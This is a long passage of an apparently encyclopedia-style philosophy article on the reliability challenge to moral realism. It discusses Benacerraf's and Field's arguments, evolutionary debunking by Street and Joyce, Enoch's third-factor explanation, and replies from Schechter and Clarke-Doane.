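# What the reliability challenge to moral realism demands: correlation, sensitivity, safety, modal security or explanation

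## The challenge and the kind of realism it targets

In the reliability challenge, philosophers ask moral realists how our moral beliefs come to be mostly true if moral facts do not depend on us. Realists about mathematics faced the challenge first, and realists about logic and about what is possible face it too. It is also called the access problem or the Benacerraf–Field challenge, after the philosophers of mathematics Paul Benacerraf and Hartry Field. Many who write about it think the difficulty is real, but they disagree about what a realist would have to show to meet it.

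Street (2006), in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*, used the claim that Hitler was morally depraved to explain what realism about value amounts to. The truth of this claim depends partly on Hitler's own attitudes, since it would have been false had he valued peace and human rights instead of dictatorial power and genocide. But realists hold that, given what he did value, the claim is true whatever anyone, including Hitler, thinks of it or would think after any amount of reflection. This is usually called stance-independence. Shafer-Landau (2012), in *Evolutionary Debunking, Moral Realism and Moral Knowledge*, adds that sincere moral judgements express beliefs and that some of these beliefs are true, both of which realists mostly take for granted.

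Antirealists deny that there are moral truths independent of the whole set of attitudes we have or would have on reflection. They need not hold that judging something to be right makes it right. A constructivist, for instance, may hold that what a person has reason to do depends on which of her judgements would survive if she brought them all into balance with one another, so her current judgements can be wrong.

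Non-naturalist realists also claim that moral facts, such as the fact that Hitler was depraved, are not natural facts and play no part in causal explanations. On their view, Hitler's orders and the hatreds behind them had effects, but the fact that these were depraved had no effects of its own. A naturalist, by contrast, may identify moral properties with certain natural ones, much as water is identical with H2O, in which case moral facts can cause things.

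Either feature alone, independence from our attitudes or causal idleness, would be manageable. If our attitudes helped to settle what is right and wrong, it would be no surprise that our moral beliefs are often true. If moral facts were independent of us but had effects, they could shape our beliefs in the way that a vase on a table does. Light from the vase reaches a person's eyes and she comes to believe that a vase is there. If the vase were removed, she would ordinarily stop believing this. Clarke-Doane (2016) points out in *What Is the Benacerraf Problem?* that we can also say something about why creatures like us have eyes that work (evolution) and about how they work (neurophysiology). This explanation is still a sketch, and it relies on perception at every step, so it would not persuade a sceptic who suspects that he is a brain in a vat. But it does make sense of our reliability given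 what we already believe about the world. The non-naturalist can appeal to neither attitudes nor causes, and it is hard to see what else could explain the reliability of our moral beliefs.

### Benacerraf's argument about numbers

The debate began with an argument about mathematics. In *Mathematical Truth*, Benacerraf (1973) compared the sentences "There are at least three large cities older than New York" and "There are at least three perfect numbers greater than 17." (A perfect number is the sum of its smaller divisors, as 28 is the sum of 1, 2, 4, 7 and 14.) Because the sentences look alike, Benacerraf thought a theory of truth should treat them alike. The first is true because certain cities stand in a certain relation to New York, so the second should be true because certain numbers stand in a certain relation to 17. This is the realist reading of mathematics. But he also thought a theory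 of truth should leave it intelligible how we know the truths we know, and the realist reading had difficulty meeting this requirement.

The trouble came from the theory of knowledge that Benacerraf favoured. For Hermione to know that the black object in her hand is a truffle, the fact that it is a truffle must, in some suitable way, be part of a causal explanation of her belief that it is one. More generally, to know that a sentence is true, a person must stand in some causal relation to the things the sentence is about. Benacerraf supported this by looking at how we argue that someone lacks knowledge. We may grant that a claim is true and that the person reasons normally, and still say that he cannot know it because he was never at a place and time that put him in contact with the evidence. Numbers, as mathematicians and philosophers normally conceive of them, cannot stand in causal relations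 to anyone, so on this theory nobody could know anything about them, which is absurd.

Kurt Gödel had already replied to a worry of this sort. The axioms of set theory, he wrote, "force themselves upon us as being true", and he saw no reason to trust this kind of perception less than the senses. Benacerraf found the comparison unconvincing. We have at least the beginnings of a causal account of how the senses connect with their objects, but Gödel calls mathematical intuition a kind of perception without giving any such account of it.

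How much of this holds depends on the causal theory, which few philosophers now accept. Goldman (1967) proposed it in *A Causal Theory of Knowing* to solve a puzzle Edmund Gettier had raised about knowledge. Smith has excellent evidence that Jones owns a Ford. He infers that either Jones owns a Ford or Brown is in Barcelona, picking the town at random. In fact Jones owns no Ford and was driving a rented car, but Brown happens to be in Barcelona. Smith's belief is true and well supported, yet it isn't knowledge. Goldman thought this was because the fact that makes the belief true had nothing to do with Smith's holding it, so he proposed that knowledge requires a causal connection between the fact and the belief.

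Goldman limited the proposal to empirical knowledge on the first page of his paper. He thought the older analysis, on which knowledge is justified true belief, was good enough for non-empirical truths. Benacerraf applied the theory to the area Goldman had left out because he thought that a theory of knowledge that works only for medium-sized objects may be wrong even about those. But by that reasoning the theory has to work for other things too, and it has difficulties even with some clearly empirical knowledge.

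General truths are a problem for the requirement that a known fact be a cause of our belief in it. We know that all human beings are mortal, but the deaths still to come have not caused anybody to believe it. Goldman saw this problem and considered someone who watches George, John and Oscar die and infers that everyone dies. Each death is a cause of the belief, and the general fact is logically related to each death, so Goldman counted the general fact as a cause too. But every statement entails every logical truth. If entailment is enough of a logical relation, then every logical truth is a cause of every belief that has a cause, and the requirement hardly excludes anything.

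Distant events are also a problem for the causal theory of knowledge. Goldman accounted for knowledge of the future by allowing a belief and the event it concerns to share a cause. If a man tells you on Sunday that he will go downtown on Monday, and he goes, his intention caused both your belief and his trip. But you may well know that a loose rock is falling right now somewhere on a planet a thousand light years away. Nothing from that fall has reached us, and no intention or anything like it caused both the fall and the belief. Clarke-Doane cites general truths and distant events as cases where the theory does not seem to work. Goldman himself gave it up long ago, and Clarke-Doane reports that philosophers have almost universally rejected it for reasons that have nothing to do with mathematics.

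*Justification and Explanation in Mathematics and Morality* (Clarke-Doane 2015) gives, in a footnote, a further reason not to apply Benacerraf's argument directly to ethics. The claim that Hitler was depraved is about Hitler, who had causal effects. If "generosity is a virtue" is instead about generosity, with which nobody can causally interact, then "red is a colour" is about redness and raises the same difficulty. That difficulty is the old problem of universals, which is not specific to morality.

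The footnote seems right, and it helps locate the non-naturalist's difficulty. The things that moral beliefs are about are within causal reach, but the moral facts about them are not. We can ask, without assuming any theory of knowledge, how our beliefs manage to agree with those facts. Field asked roughly this question about mathematics, and nearly all later discussion starts from him.

### Debunking arguments

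Most moral philosophers meet the problem in another form, as an argument from the origins of our moral beliefs. Arguments of this type are common in ordinary life. In an example of Shafer-Landau's, a man says there are exactly 5,422,000,000,000 fish in the sea. You cannot tell whether he is even close. Then you learn that he took the number from the United States trade deficit for 2011. He could still be right by luck, and you have no better figure to offer, but you now have good reason to discount his because the trade deficit has no discernible connection with the number of fish.

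We also discount the colour judgements of people in tinted glasses, but in that case we know what colours things are and how the tint changes their appearance. The moral debunker cannot argue this way, because if we could tell true moral beliefs from false ones, we could use the true ones to correct any distortion. So the debunker has to argue, as in the case of the fish, that the origin of our moral beliefs has no connection with the moral facts, whatever those facts are.

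Street's version starts from natural selection, which she argues has had an enormous influence on what we value. For example, we think that something's helping us survive counts in its favour, that we owe more to our own children than to strangers, and that we should do good to those who have done good to us. Selection influenced these judgements indirectly. It acted on simple tendencies to feel that something is called for, of a kind that chimpanzees seem to share, and those tendencies then influenced our considered judgements. The realist has to say how this influence relates to the independent moral truths. If there is no relation, relying on our values is like setting out for Bermuda and letting wind and tide steer the boat; we might arrive, but only by a fluke. Reflection won't correct the problem, because it tests some value judgements against others, and selection has influenced them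 all.

If there is instead a relation, the obvious candidate is that ancestors who grasped moral truths left more offspring. Street thinks this is poor science, because the truth of a moral judgement adds nothing to the explanation of why making it was useful. Judging that one should return a favour was useful because it led people to return favours, much as a reflex is useful because it pulls the hand off a hot surface. She concludes that realism is false, and that antirealists, who hold that moral truths depend on our attitudes, can accept the biology without becoming sceptics. In *The Evolution of Morality* (2006) and later work, Richard Joyce challenges the justification of moral beliefs instead. He thinks that if we have a well-confirmed account of how people came to make moral judgements that doesn't presuppose that any of them are true, moral beliefs lose whatever benefit of the doubt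 we had given them.

An evolutionary origin is not enough to discredit a belief. Selection favoured whatever beliefs about tigers helped our ancestors survive, whether or not they were true, and nobody takes this as a reason to doubt that tigers exist. In *The Limits of Rational Belief Revision*, Vavova argues that debunkers need a further premise, which they seldom state, that the true moral beliefs are not the same as the useful ones. Useful beliefs about tigers are mostly true, because false ones put people in danger. Most of us think morality is different, since we have no obligation to have as many children as possible even if doing so would spread our genes. Vavova infers that the argument also threatens antirealists who agree that there is more to morality than fitness.

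If so, the non-naturalist's position is special for reasons that don't depend on biology. Non-naturalists already accept, independently of any evolutionary argument, that moral facts do not help to explain our moral beliefs. Any causal history of those beliefs would raise the same question for them, whether it involved evolution, upbringing or something else. This is a good reason to treat the evolutionary arguments as restatements of the problem about mathematics, as Clarke-Doane does.

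### Terms that the debate relies on

A truth is necessary if it could not have been false, and contingent if it could. For example, it is contingent that a café opens at eight, since the owner might have chosen nine, but it is necessary that a customer who orders two coffees and three teas orders five drinks.

Philosophers often put this in terms of possible worlds. A possible world is a complete way things could have been, and the actual world is one of them. If a coin has just landed heads, there are possible worlds in which it landed tails. But there is no possible world in which it landed heads on both of two tosses and yet landed heads fewer than twice. Necessary truths hold in every possible world, while contingent truths hold in the actual world but not in every possible world. For most purposes, possible worlds are a way of keeping track of possibilities, and using them doesn't require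 believing that the other worlds exist somewhere.

They are useful mainly for conditionals about what would have happened, such as "if Anna's alarm had not rung, she would have missed her train". On the standard account, which goes back to Robert Stalnaker and David Lewis, we look at the nearest worlds in which the alarm did not ring, which are those that otherwise differ from ours as little as possible. The conditional is true if Anna misses her train in them. In other worlds the alarm is silent and a neighbour hammers on her door at six for no reason, but these are further off and do not count. The same ordering explains what "could easily have happened" means. If the battery in Anna's alarm clock was almost flat, she could easily have missed the train, because she misses it in some world close to ours. Exactly what makes one world closer than another is a matter of judgement, and people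 can disagree about it.

Knowledge also differs from justification. A person is justified in a belief when she has good enough reason to hold it. If she reads in a dependable timetable that the train leaves at ten past seven, she is justified in believing so, even if the company has changed the time without telling anyone. She does not know it, because it is false. Smith's belief about the Ford and Barcelona was both true and justified, but still fell short of knowledge. Benacerraf's argument was about knowledge, while Joyce's is about justification. Losing justification would be worse, since a person who lacks knowledge may still be reasonable in believing as she does.

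Evidence can take away justification in two ways. Suppose a chair looks blue to you. If the maker's catalogue lists it only in green, you have rebutting evidence, which is evidence that the chair is not blue. If your optometrist tells you that your colour vision may be faulty, as in a case of Vavova's, you have undermining evidence. The chair may still be blue, but its looking blue to you is no longer much of a reason to think so. Joyce gives another example, a pill that makes people believe that Napoleon lost at Waterloo. Learning that somebody once slipped you the pill undermines your belief that he lost, but it isn't evidence that he won.

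Debunkers do not always say whether they are arguing that moral judgements are false or that they are unjustified. The philosophers Sterelny and Fraser list conclusions ranging from the claim that moral judgements are false, to the claim that they are probably false, to the claim that they are unjustified, at least as judgements about an objective domain. Street sometimes draws the stronger kind of conclusion, arguing that there are so many possible systems of value that one with no connection to the truth is probably mostly wrong. The reliability challenge needs only the weaker claim, that our moral beliefs are unjustified. Someone who raises it can grant that these beliefs are true and that we were justified in holding them, and ask whether we still are once we see that we cannot account for their being true.

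### What an answer might have to show

The proposals about what a realist owes in reply differ a good deal:

- Field asks for an explanation of why beliefs and facts in the domain agree as often as they do.
- On a second proposal the beliefs must be sensitive, which means that we would not have held them, by the same method, had they been false.
- Others ask that the beliefs be safe, so that we could not easily have gone wrong about these or similar matters by the method we used.
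- Defenders of modal security hold that evidence undermines a belief only if it gives us reason to doubt that the belief is sensitive or safe.
- Explanationists require an explanatory connection between the belief and the fact, and hold that to learn that there is none is to lose one's justification.

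## Field's demand to explain a correlation

Field, who thinks there are no numbers, published his version of the problem in *Realism, Mathematics, and Modality* (1989). His opponents were platonists, who hold that mathematics describes abstract objects with no location and no effects. Platonists normally also think that mathematicians are seldom wrong about mathematics. Field thought that this success needs an explanation and that platonists could not give one. Liggins (2006), in *Is there a good epistemological argument against platonism?*, stresses that the complaint is about platonism itself, not the particular theories platonists have offered so far. If mathematical objects have no effects, every platonist theory will have trouble explaining how mathematicians come to be right about them.

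In one of Field's non-mathematical examples, you believe that nothing is going on between John and Judy, and then a friend tells you that all through the past year people kept seeing them close together, in cinemas, cafés, clubs and museums. You would probably start to suspect that they are a couple. *Our Reliability Is in Principle Explainable* (Baras 2016) gives a similar example with coins. If someone tosses a fair coin a hundred times, the chance of getting exactly the sequence she gets is 1 in 2<sup>100</sup>, but nobody thinks this needs explaining, because the coin had to land in some sequence. If she tosses two coins a hundred times each and the sequences match perfectly, the chance of a match is also 1 in 2<sup>100</sup>, but we suspect that something connects the coins. So a match can call for explanation even when it is no more improbable than an outcome that doesn't.

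Baras sets out Field's reasoning as a numbered argument that applies to any domain of facts that are independent of us and have no effects. For morality it goes roughly like this:

1. Non-naturalist realists who are not sceptics are committed to a correlation between our moral beliefs and the moral facts: for most moral claims p, if we believe p, then p.
2. This correlation is striking.
3. If moral facts neither cause our moral beliefs nor depend on them, it appears in principle impossible to explain the correlation.
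4. If a theory implies a striking correlation that it appears in principle impossible to explain, that is a strong reason to reject the theory.
5. So there is a strong reason to reject non-naturalist realism, or at least to stop combining it with the view that our moral beliefs are mostly true.

The correlation in the first premise is between what we believe and what is so. We believe that cruelty is wrong, and it is wrong; we believe that we ought to keep our promises, and we ought to. The same holds for many other moral beliefs. Nutting (2020), in *Benacerraf, Field, and the agreement of mathematicians*, notes that Field tries to state the problem without the words "know" and "true". Field avoids "true" so as not to presuppose that truth is a kind of correspondence between sentences and the world.

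The words "in principle" in the third and fourth premises mean that Field's principle applies only if there is some reason to think that we will never find an explanation for the correlation. When we cannot yet explain a striking correlation, we normally look for an explanation. People justifiably trusted their eyes long before anybody could explain how sight works. In the moral case, the reason to think that we will never find an explanation is that realists have ruled out the two most obvious kinds, that the facts shape the beliefs and that the beliefs shape the facts.

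A theist might say that God, being all-knowing and good, made our minds so that our moral beliefs would be mostly right. But some theists also hold that at least some moral facts do not depend on God. Baras (2017), in *A reliability challenge to theistic Platonism*, points out that these theists must then explain how God's beliefs come to match those facts, and he knows of no such explanation. If the independence of moral facts is a reason to think that nobody could explain why our beliefs match them, he sees no reason to treat God's beliefs differently.

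We can observe that John and Judy are together, but we cannot observe the moral facts and check that our moral beliefs match them. Baras thinks this difference doesn't matter, because the realist's own theory commits her to the correlation. That seems right, but she could still give up the correlation by conceding that our moral beliefs are mostly false, whereas we can't plausibly deny that people saw John and Judy together. Few realists want to make this concession, but the argument does not by itself show which of her commitments a realist should drop.

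### What Field does not assume

Benacerraf's argument relies on a condition on knowledge. Arguments like his need a condition that is strict enough to exclude mathematics but still believable, and this is hard to find because a platonist can always reply that mathematics is the obvious counterexample to any proposed condition. Field avoids this difficulty because he proposes no condition on knowledge. According to Liggins, Field relies only on the idea that we ought to reject an account of mathematics if it leaves us unable to explain why mathematicians are so often right.

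Kasa (2010), in *On Field's Epistemological Argument Against Platonism*, disagrees, holding that the argument is valid only if knowledge has a causal condition. But in the numbered version above, the conclusion follows from the premises, and none of them mentions knowledge. Any causal assumption must therefore be in the support for a premise, most likely the third. Someone who assumes that an explanation would have to be causal might, for that reason alone, find it obvious that nobody could explain the correlation. Field claims only that it is very hard to see what a convincing non-causal explanation would look like, so a realist can answer him by producing one.

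Field's argument does not rely on a strict theory of knowledge, so adopting a lenient one may not answer it. Some theories make knowledge of abstract objects easy to get, for instance by holding that understanding certain sentences is enough to justify us in believing them. According to Topey, an argument adapted from Field's defeats appeals to these theories too.

Field also doesn't need to assume that the facts in question are about strange objects. Clarke-Doane makes this point, though he thinks Field himself may not have noticed it. Suppose a philosopher thinks there are no properties, and so no such thing as goodness, only people and actions to which the word "good" does or doesn't apply. If she also thinks the word applies to them independently of what anyone thinks, she still has to explain how we manage to apply it correctly.

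According to Joshua Schechter, who has written on the same challenge to our knowledge of logic, the problem comes from objectivity. A domain is objective in his sense if not every practice of forming beliefs about it would count as correct. Field accepts that full-blooded platonism, the view that every consistent mathematical theory is true of some mathematical objects, avoids the problem, although numbers are just as abstract on this view as on any other. Clarke-Doane agrees that abstract objects are not the source of the problem, but he does not think that objectivity is either. He argues that realists about an objective domain may also be able to meet Field's demand.

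### What Field grants

Field grants his opponents, for the sake of argument, that there are mathematical objects, that mathematicians' beliefs about them are mostly true, and that there may be good reasons to hold these beliefs. He asks only whether someone who accepts all this can explain why these beliefs are mostly true.

If a person loses the justification for her beliefs merely because she cannot explain something, she loses it in an ordinary way. Baras suggests, on Field's behalf, that our intuitions may justify our beliefs at first, and that later considerations can defeat this justification. Similarly, the man in Joyce's example was justified in believing that Napoleon lost at Waterloo until he heard about the pill.

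These concessions distinguish Field's argument from general scepticism. In a 2005 article, John Burgess and Gideon Rosen objected to a similar argument on the grounds that it could also be used against perception. They granted that nobody has shown that mathematicians arrived at their axioms by a reliable process, but doubted that anybody has shown this for ordinary perceptual judgements either. Philosophers of perception disagree about what justifies these judgements, and it would be unreasonable to tell scientists not to trust their instrument readings until philosophers settle the question.

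Liggins replies that Burgess and Rosen confuse explaining how our beliefs come to be justified with explaining how they come to be reliable. These tasks would differ even if a justified belief were simply one that came from a reliable process, because we could explain the reliability without showing that reliability is enough for justification. Field asks only about reliability. A real counterpart of his argument for perception would need a philosophical theory that makes it mysterious how we could ever be right about what we see. If someone held that vases are real but have no effect on light or on anything else, it would be very hard to say how people can tell where the vases are. We would reject that theory and go on believing that there is a vase on the table.

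A realist may rely on moral claims when she explains our moral reliability. For example, she may assume that cruelty is wrong when she explains how we come to be right about cruelty. The usual account of how we see a vase similarly relies on perception throughout, and this is no objection to it, since the account isn't meant to refute scepticism.

The philosopher Øystein Linnebo, quoted by Nutting, describes what he calls the Boring Explanation of why someone's mathematical beliefs are true. Jones's are true because he was a good student and what his teachers taught him at school was true. In the moral version, Jones is right that cruelty is wrong because his parents taught him so, and cruelty is wrong. All of this may be correct, but it leaves us wondering how his parents' moral beliefs came to match the moral facts. We can better explain why we are right about a vase we see, because the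 vase helps produce our belief. Linnebo did not think that the Boring Explanation answers Field, and he seems right, at least if we set aside whether the truths in question could have been otherwise.

One might object that even this much begs the question, and Baras calls this perhaps the strongest suspicion about his own answer to Field. If someone asks whether your moral beliefs are any good, you can hardly reply by citing them. It is natural to think that when we consider whether something is true, we should set aside our belief that it is and look for independent support. For example, someone whose optometrist has told him that his colour vision may be faulty cannot reassure himself by saying that the chair is blue and looks blue to him.

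However, that person can ask a friend what colour the chair is or look it up in the catalogue. If he had to set aside everything anyone had ever learned through the senses, he could not check his colour vision at all, or take the optometrist's word that anything was wrong. A realist who has to set aside all her moral beliefs at once is in this position. Baras reports an argument of Roger White's that simple versions of the rule about independent support would leave us doubting everything. If we apply the rule to the realist but not to people who trust their senses, we need a reason to treat them differently.

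Whether or not the rule holds in general, it does not help Field, because his argument is a reductio. He assumes that the realist is right and tries to show that this leads to trouble, so he cannot object when she relies on that assumption. A different challenger could refuse to grant that our moral beliefs are true, but she would then have to explain why the same refusal would not cast doubt on our beliefs about tables and vases.

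The concession limits what the realist can show by answering Field, though. She would show that her moral beliefs fit with what she believes about where they came from, but not that they are true or that she ever had good reason to hold them. Clarke-Doane, who thinks she may be able to answer Field, admits this. He adds that some theologians might defend their doctrines in much the same way, and he does not think this would show that those doctrines are in good standing.

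### Different wordings of the demand

Field has asked for different things at different times. In 1989 he asked platonists to explain how our beliefs about remote mathematical objects "can so well reflect the facts about them". This wording gives little indication of what kind of explanation he wanted.

In a 2005 paper, Field suggested that the problem comes from the thought that our mathematical beliefs would have been the same even if the mathematical truths had been different. Put this way, the challenge would require a moral realist to show that our moral beliefs would have varied with the moral facts, so that if cruelty had been perfectly all right, we would have thought so. The obvious worry is that it may make no sense to suppose that cruelty could have been all right.

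Field considered this worry in 1989. He replied that we can drop the talk of varying the facts "without much loss", because there is still the actual correlation between our believing p and its being the case that p. The demand would then concern only the actual world. If most of our moral beliefs are true, the realist has to explain why, regardless of what we would have believed if things had been different. Baras points out that philosophers often take reliability to require a correlation across a range of close possible worlds as well, but that Field does not present it this way.

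In a 1996 paper on our knowledge of logic, Field worded the demand a third way, asking for a unified explanation, and he used John and Judy to illustrate it. Suppose we can explain separately why each of them went everywhere they did. In Baras's version of the story, John went to a café on the first of March because he needed a break from writing, and Judy went there because she felt like a muffin. On the ninth, John went to the cinema to celebrate finishing his draft, and Judy went because it was her last chance to see a certain film. Even if we explained every outing that year in this way, it would still look like an amazing coincidence that they were always in the same place. Field wanted a general explanation that would work whatever the details of where John and Judy were. Baras thinks this is slightly too strict. He thinks we would be satisfied if something about the particular places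 made it hard for them to miss each other.

A love affair would explain the movements of both John and Judy by giving them a common cause. Clarke-Doane objects that requiring a unified explanation to give beliefs and facts a common cause too would bring back the causal requirement that Field was trying to do without. Field admitted that the idea of an explanation's not being unified is "less than crystal clear". He tried to clarify it by saying that a bad explanation gives no sense to the idea that our logical beliefs would have been different if the logical facts had been. So, at least in that passage, his demand for unity is the same as the demand about varying the facts.

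Only the demand to explain the actual correlation clearly avoids asking what we would have believed if the facts had been different, but it is also the hardest to assess. Clarke-Doane says that on a good reading of the challenge, it must be plausible both that realists cannot give the explanation, even in principle, and that their inability to give it undermines their beliefs. He thinks no reading meets both conditions. If Field is asking only about the actual correlation, Clarke-Doane allows that realists may in some sense be unable to explain it, but he doesn't see why this should undermine their beliefs if they can still show that they were almost bound to be right.

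### Whether the challenge threatens the beliefs or the theory

This objection assumes that Field meant to undermine our mathematical beliefs, and not everyone agrees that he did. Field wrote in 1989 that if explaining our reliability appears impossible in principle, this tends to undermine "the belief in mathematical entities". In *What is Field's Epistemological Objection to Platonism?*, Sjölin Wirling (2019) distinguishes two ways of reading him.

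On the sceptical reading, our ordinary mathematical beliefs, such as the belief that 2 + 2 = 4, lose their justification if it appears impossible to explain why they are reliable. If platonism is true, this does appear impossible, so we are not justified in believing that 2 + 2 = 4. But we surely are justified, so we should reject platonism. On the ontological reading, ordinary mathematical beliefs are never in danger. If a theory makes it appear impossible to explain our reliability, we should reject the objects the theory posits, and so we should reject the platonist's numbers.

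Clarke-Doane adopts the sceptical reading of Field. Liggins has long defended something like the ontological reading. In *The Reality of Field's Epistemological Challenge to Platonism* (2018), he argues that Clarke-Doane's case against Field rests on a misunderstanding. Nutting agrees with Liggins. She takes "the belief in mathematical entities" to mean belief in platonism, and points out that philosophers can reject platonism and still believe that 2 + 3 = 5.

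They seem to have the better case about Field's 1989 book. But Nutting remarks that Clarke-Doane also draws on Field's more recent work. The wording there favours Clarke-Doane. In the 2005 sentence about varying the facts, Field says that the thought "undermines those beliefs", and the beliefs he has just mentioned are our mathematical ones. So Field may have put the point both ways.

In ethics, someone who accepts the argument on the ontological reading should give up the view that there are non-natural moral facts, but she can go on believing that cruelty is wrong, perhaps as an antirealist of Street's kind. On the sceptical reading, she can also give up realism and keep the belief, but if she remains a realist, she should stop believing that cruelty is wrong. The difference also matters for Clarke-Doane's main defence of realism, which is a principle about evidence that undermines a belief.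 If the missing explanation is instead a direct reason to think that realism is false, the principle does not rule it out.

Both readings need more support than their defenders have given them. The sceptical reading relies on a claim about what justified belief requires. This claim is weaker than a causal theory of knowledge, but philosophers disagree about justification almost as much as they do about knowledge. The ontological reading avoids any such claim, but Sjölin Wirling asks why a failure to explain our reliability should count against the existence of anything. Having to accept our reliability as a brute fact is frustrating, but it is not clear that numbers, if they exist, must help us explain how we come to have true beliefs about them.

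Many mathematical platonists believe in numbers because our best scientific theories seem to need them, and Field meant his argument to work even if those theories do need them. He would therefore have to show that the lack of an explanation for the correlation either outweighs this reason for belief or stops it from being a reason. Sjölin Wirling finds no good account of how it could do either. Non-naturalists about morality cannot appeal to science in the same way, because on their view moral facts explain nothing that happens. The missing explanation may therefore have less to outweigh in their case.

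The example of John and Judy suggests a way to fill this gap. We give up the idea that there is nothing between them because a better hypothesis makes it unsurprising that they are always together. Similarly, if antirealists can explain why our moral beliefs are mostly true and realists cannot, that is a point in favour of antirealism. But this makes the argument a comparison between theories, and a realist could concede this point and hold that her theory does better overall. According to Baras, Kieran Setiya thinks that other considerations outweigh Field's. Field wanted a stronger conclusion, since he said that the lack of an explanation tends to undermine the belief whatever reasons we may have for it. In *Neutrality and Force in Field's Epistemological Objection to Platonism* (2024), Sjölin Wirling argues that there is a general tension between two features that attract philosophers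 to Field's objection, which are that it seems to avoid controversial assumptions about knowledge and justification and that it seems especially forceful. She finds no version in the literature that has both.

Melanson (2011), in *Reassessing the Epistemological Challenge to Mathematical Platonism*, denies that our failure to explain our reliability defeats anything. In his view, it is only part of platonists' larger failure to establish that we are reliable about mathematical objects at all. This fits how morality differs from the case of John and Judy. We know that John and Judy were often together and lack only the explanation, but nobody has observed our moral beliefs agreeing with the moral facts.

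It is not clear what it would take to establish that we are reliable about morality. If we may not rely on any moral beliefs, we cannot do it, but we also cannot establish that our senses are reliable without relying on them. If we may rely on our moral beliefs freely, the task is too easy. We could go through them one by one, note that cruelty is wrong and that we believe it is, and conclude that all our moral beliefs are true. To do better, we would presumably have to say something about how we formed these beliefs and why beliefs formed that way would tend to be true, which is very close to what Field asked for.

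## Enoch's version and what would count as an explanation

David Enoch, a non-naturalist, thinks that Field's problem is the most serious epistemological threat to his own view. In *The epistemological challenge to metanormative realism* (2010), he tries to state the problem as strongly as he can and then to solve it. He returns to it in chapter 7 of *Taking Morality Seriously* (2011). He is concerned with normative truths in general, including truths about what people have reason to do and what is morally right.

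In the book, Enoch describes the correlation as running both ways. Very often, when we accept a normative judgement, it is true, and when we reject one, it is false. As in Field's argument, realists seem unable to explain this. But the correlation need not be very good. Enoch counts a class of beliefs as reliable if a large enough portion of it is true, which leaves room for many moral mistakes. Schechter uses a similar standard in *Five Kinds of Epistemic Arguments Against Robust Moral Realism*. A moral view picked at random from all the coherent ones would probably be far from the truth, and realists claim only that ours is much closer.

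In *The Reliability Challenge in Moral Epistemology*, Lutz thinks that Enoch's version became popular partly because it clarified Street's argument. Street says that if realism were true, our values could be mostly right only by coincidence, but she doesn't say exactly what a coincidence is or why this one should trouble us. As Lutz presents him, Enoch takes a coincidence to be a reliable correlation that nobody can explain.

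### Access, knowledge and justification

Realists are often asked to explain our epistemic access to moral truths, which Enoch accepts only as a very rough statement of the problem. Someone without access to a locked room can't enter it, but it is less clear what someone without access to moral truths can't do, if we have already granted that she has true beliefs about them and good reasons for those beliefs.

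Perhaps she lacks knowledge. But to show this we would need a condition on knowledge, as in Benacerraf's argument. Schechter, who agrees with Enoch that the difficulty of explaining our reliability is the most pressing epistemic objection to realism, advises against looking for such a condition. It isn't obvious that moral beliefs would fail the proposed conditions, all of which are controversial. For example, knowledge can't simply require that a person not be right by accident, because some accidents are harmless. Someone wins an encyclopedia of birds in a raffle, opens it at random, and reads that a European swallow flies at about 24 miles an hour. It is an accident that she believes this, but she seems to know it.

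Enoch thinks that the challenge can threaten a realist's justification, but he starts elsewhere. According to Lutz, he starts with a fact that holds whether or not the believer is aware of it, and then says that the challenge can be "internalized". A realist who becomes convinced that nobody could explain why her normative beliefs are reliable should come to believe that they are unreliable.

Lutz doubts that the challenge is about knowledge or justification. Whether most of a person's beliefs about a subject are true has little bearing on whether she knows any particular one. Someone who believes a great many conspiracy theories about the Kennedy assassination may still know that Kennedy was shot. Lutz compares Enoch's challenge with another objection to non-naturalism, that it has trouble explaining why two acts alike in every natural respect must also be alike morally. In both cases, the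 theory seems unable to explain a pattern that connects moral facts with facts of another kind, and this counts against the theory whatever knowledge requires.

That seems a fair description of Enoch's argument, and it suits his method. He suspects that there are no knock-down arguments for or against theories of this kind, so he compares how many "plausibility points" each has overall. A realist who leaves the correlation unexplained loses points, perhaps a lot, but her view can still come out ahead if it does well enough elsewhere. Schechter (2018), in *Is There a Reliability Challenge for Logic?*, similarly describes the challenge as a tension among our views. We could give up the claim that our beliefs are reliable, that the facts are objective or that they have no effects, or we could accept the tension. On this approach even a partial explanation is worth having, because the realist's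 view then loses less plausibility.

Enoch calls his explanation a pre-established harmony, after Leibniz's idea that God arranged for mind and body to agree although neither affects the other. Enoch appeals to natural selection instead of God. Loosely speaking, natural selection "aims" at survival and reproduction, and it shaped our normative beliefs accordingly. Survival is by and large good, so our beliefs developed to be at least somewhat in line with the normative truths, although neither produced the other. This is a third-factor explanation, since survival bears both on what we came to believe and on what is good. It assumes that survival is good, which is itself a normative claim. But it doesn't have to explain very much, because, as the blog Philosophical Disquisitions (2010) points out, Enoch doesn't find the correlation between our beliefs and the normative truths particularly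 impressive.

### How a mechanism works and how we came to have it

In a 2010 paper, Schechter separated two questions about a reliable way of forming beliefs. One is how it works so that it is reliable, and the other is how we came to have a reliable one. For sight, neurophysiology helps explain how it works, and evolution helps explain how we came to have it.

For basic moral principles, it may be easy to say how the mechanism works. Suppose a jammed calculator shows 12 whatever keys you press, but you only use it to add 7 and 5. It always shows 12, and 7 plus 5 could not have equaled anything else, which explains why it never gives you a wrong answer. Similarly, if our minds reliably produce the belief that cruelty is wrong, and cruelty could not have been right, then we can't be mistaken about this.

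But you might still wonder how you came to own a calculator that had jammed on the right number. Schechter thinks a question like this remains open even if we can't make sense of the truths being different. He also thinks that explaining how we came to have our mechanism doesn't answer it. That explanation could be complete and still leave it puzzling that the mechanism is reliable.

Clarke-Doane doubts that these are separate questions if we can't suppose the truths to be different. Selection may have favoured ancestors who were right about what they owed their children, or ancestors who felt bound to look after their children, a feeling that happens to be correct. He argues that to decide between these hypotheses, we would have to ask which ancestors would have done better if parents had owed their children nothing. So Schechter's question seems to depend on the supposition he meant to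 avoid.

However, there may be other ways to tell such histories apart. One calculator might show 12 because its maker added 7 and 5 and fixed the display to match, while another shows 12 because somebody dropped it. We can see the difference without imagining that 7 and 5 make 13. A defender of Clarke-Doane might answer that the relevant difference is how easily things could have gone otherwise, since the dropped calculator might well have jammed on another number. This is close to Clarke-Doane's second reply to Schechter, which he also gives to Field, that a missing explanation need not undermine beliefs that were almost bound to be right.

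### Baras's two accounts of explanation

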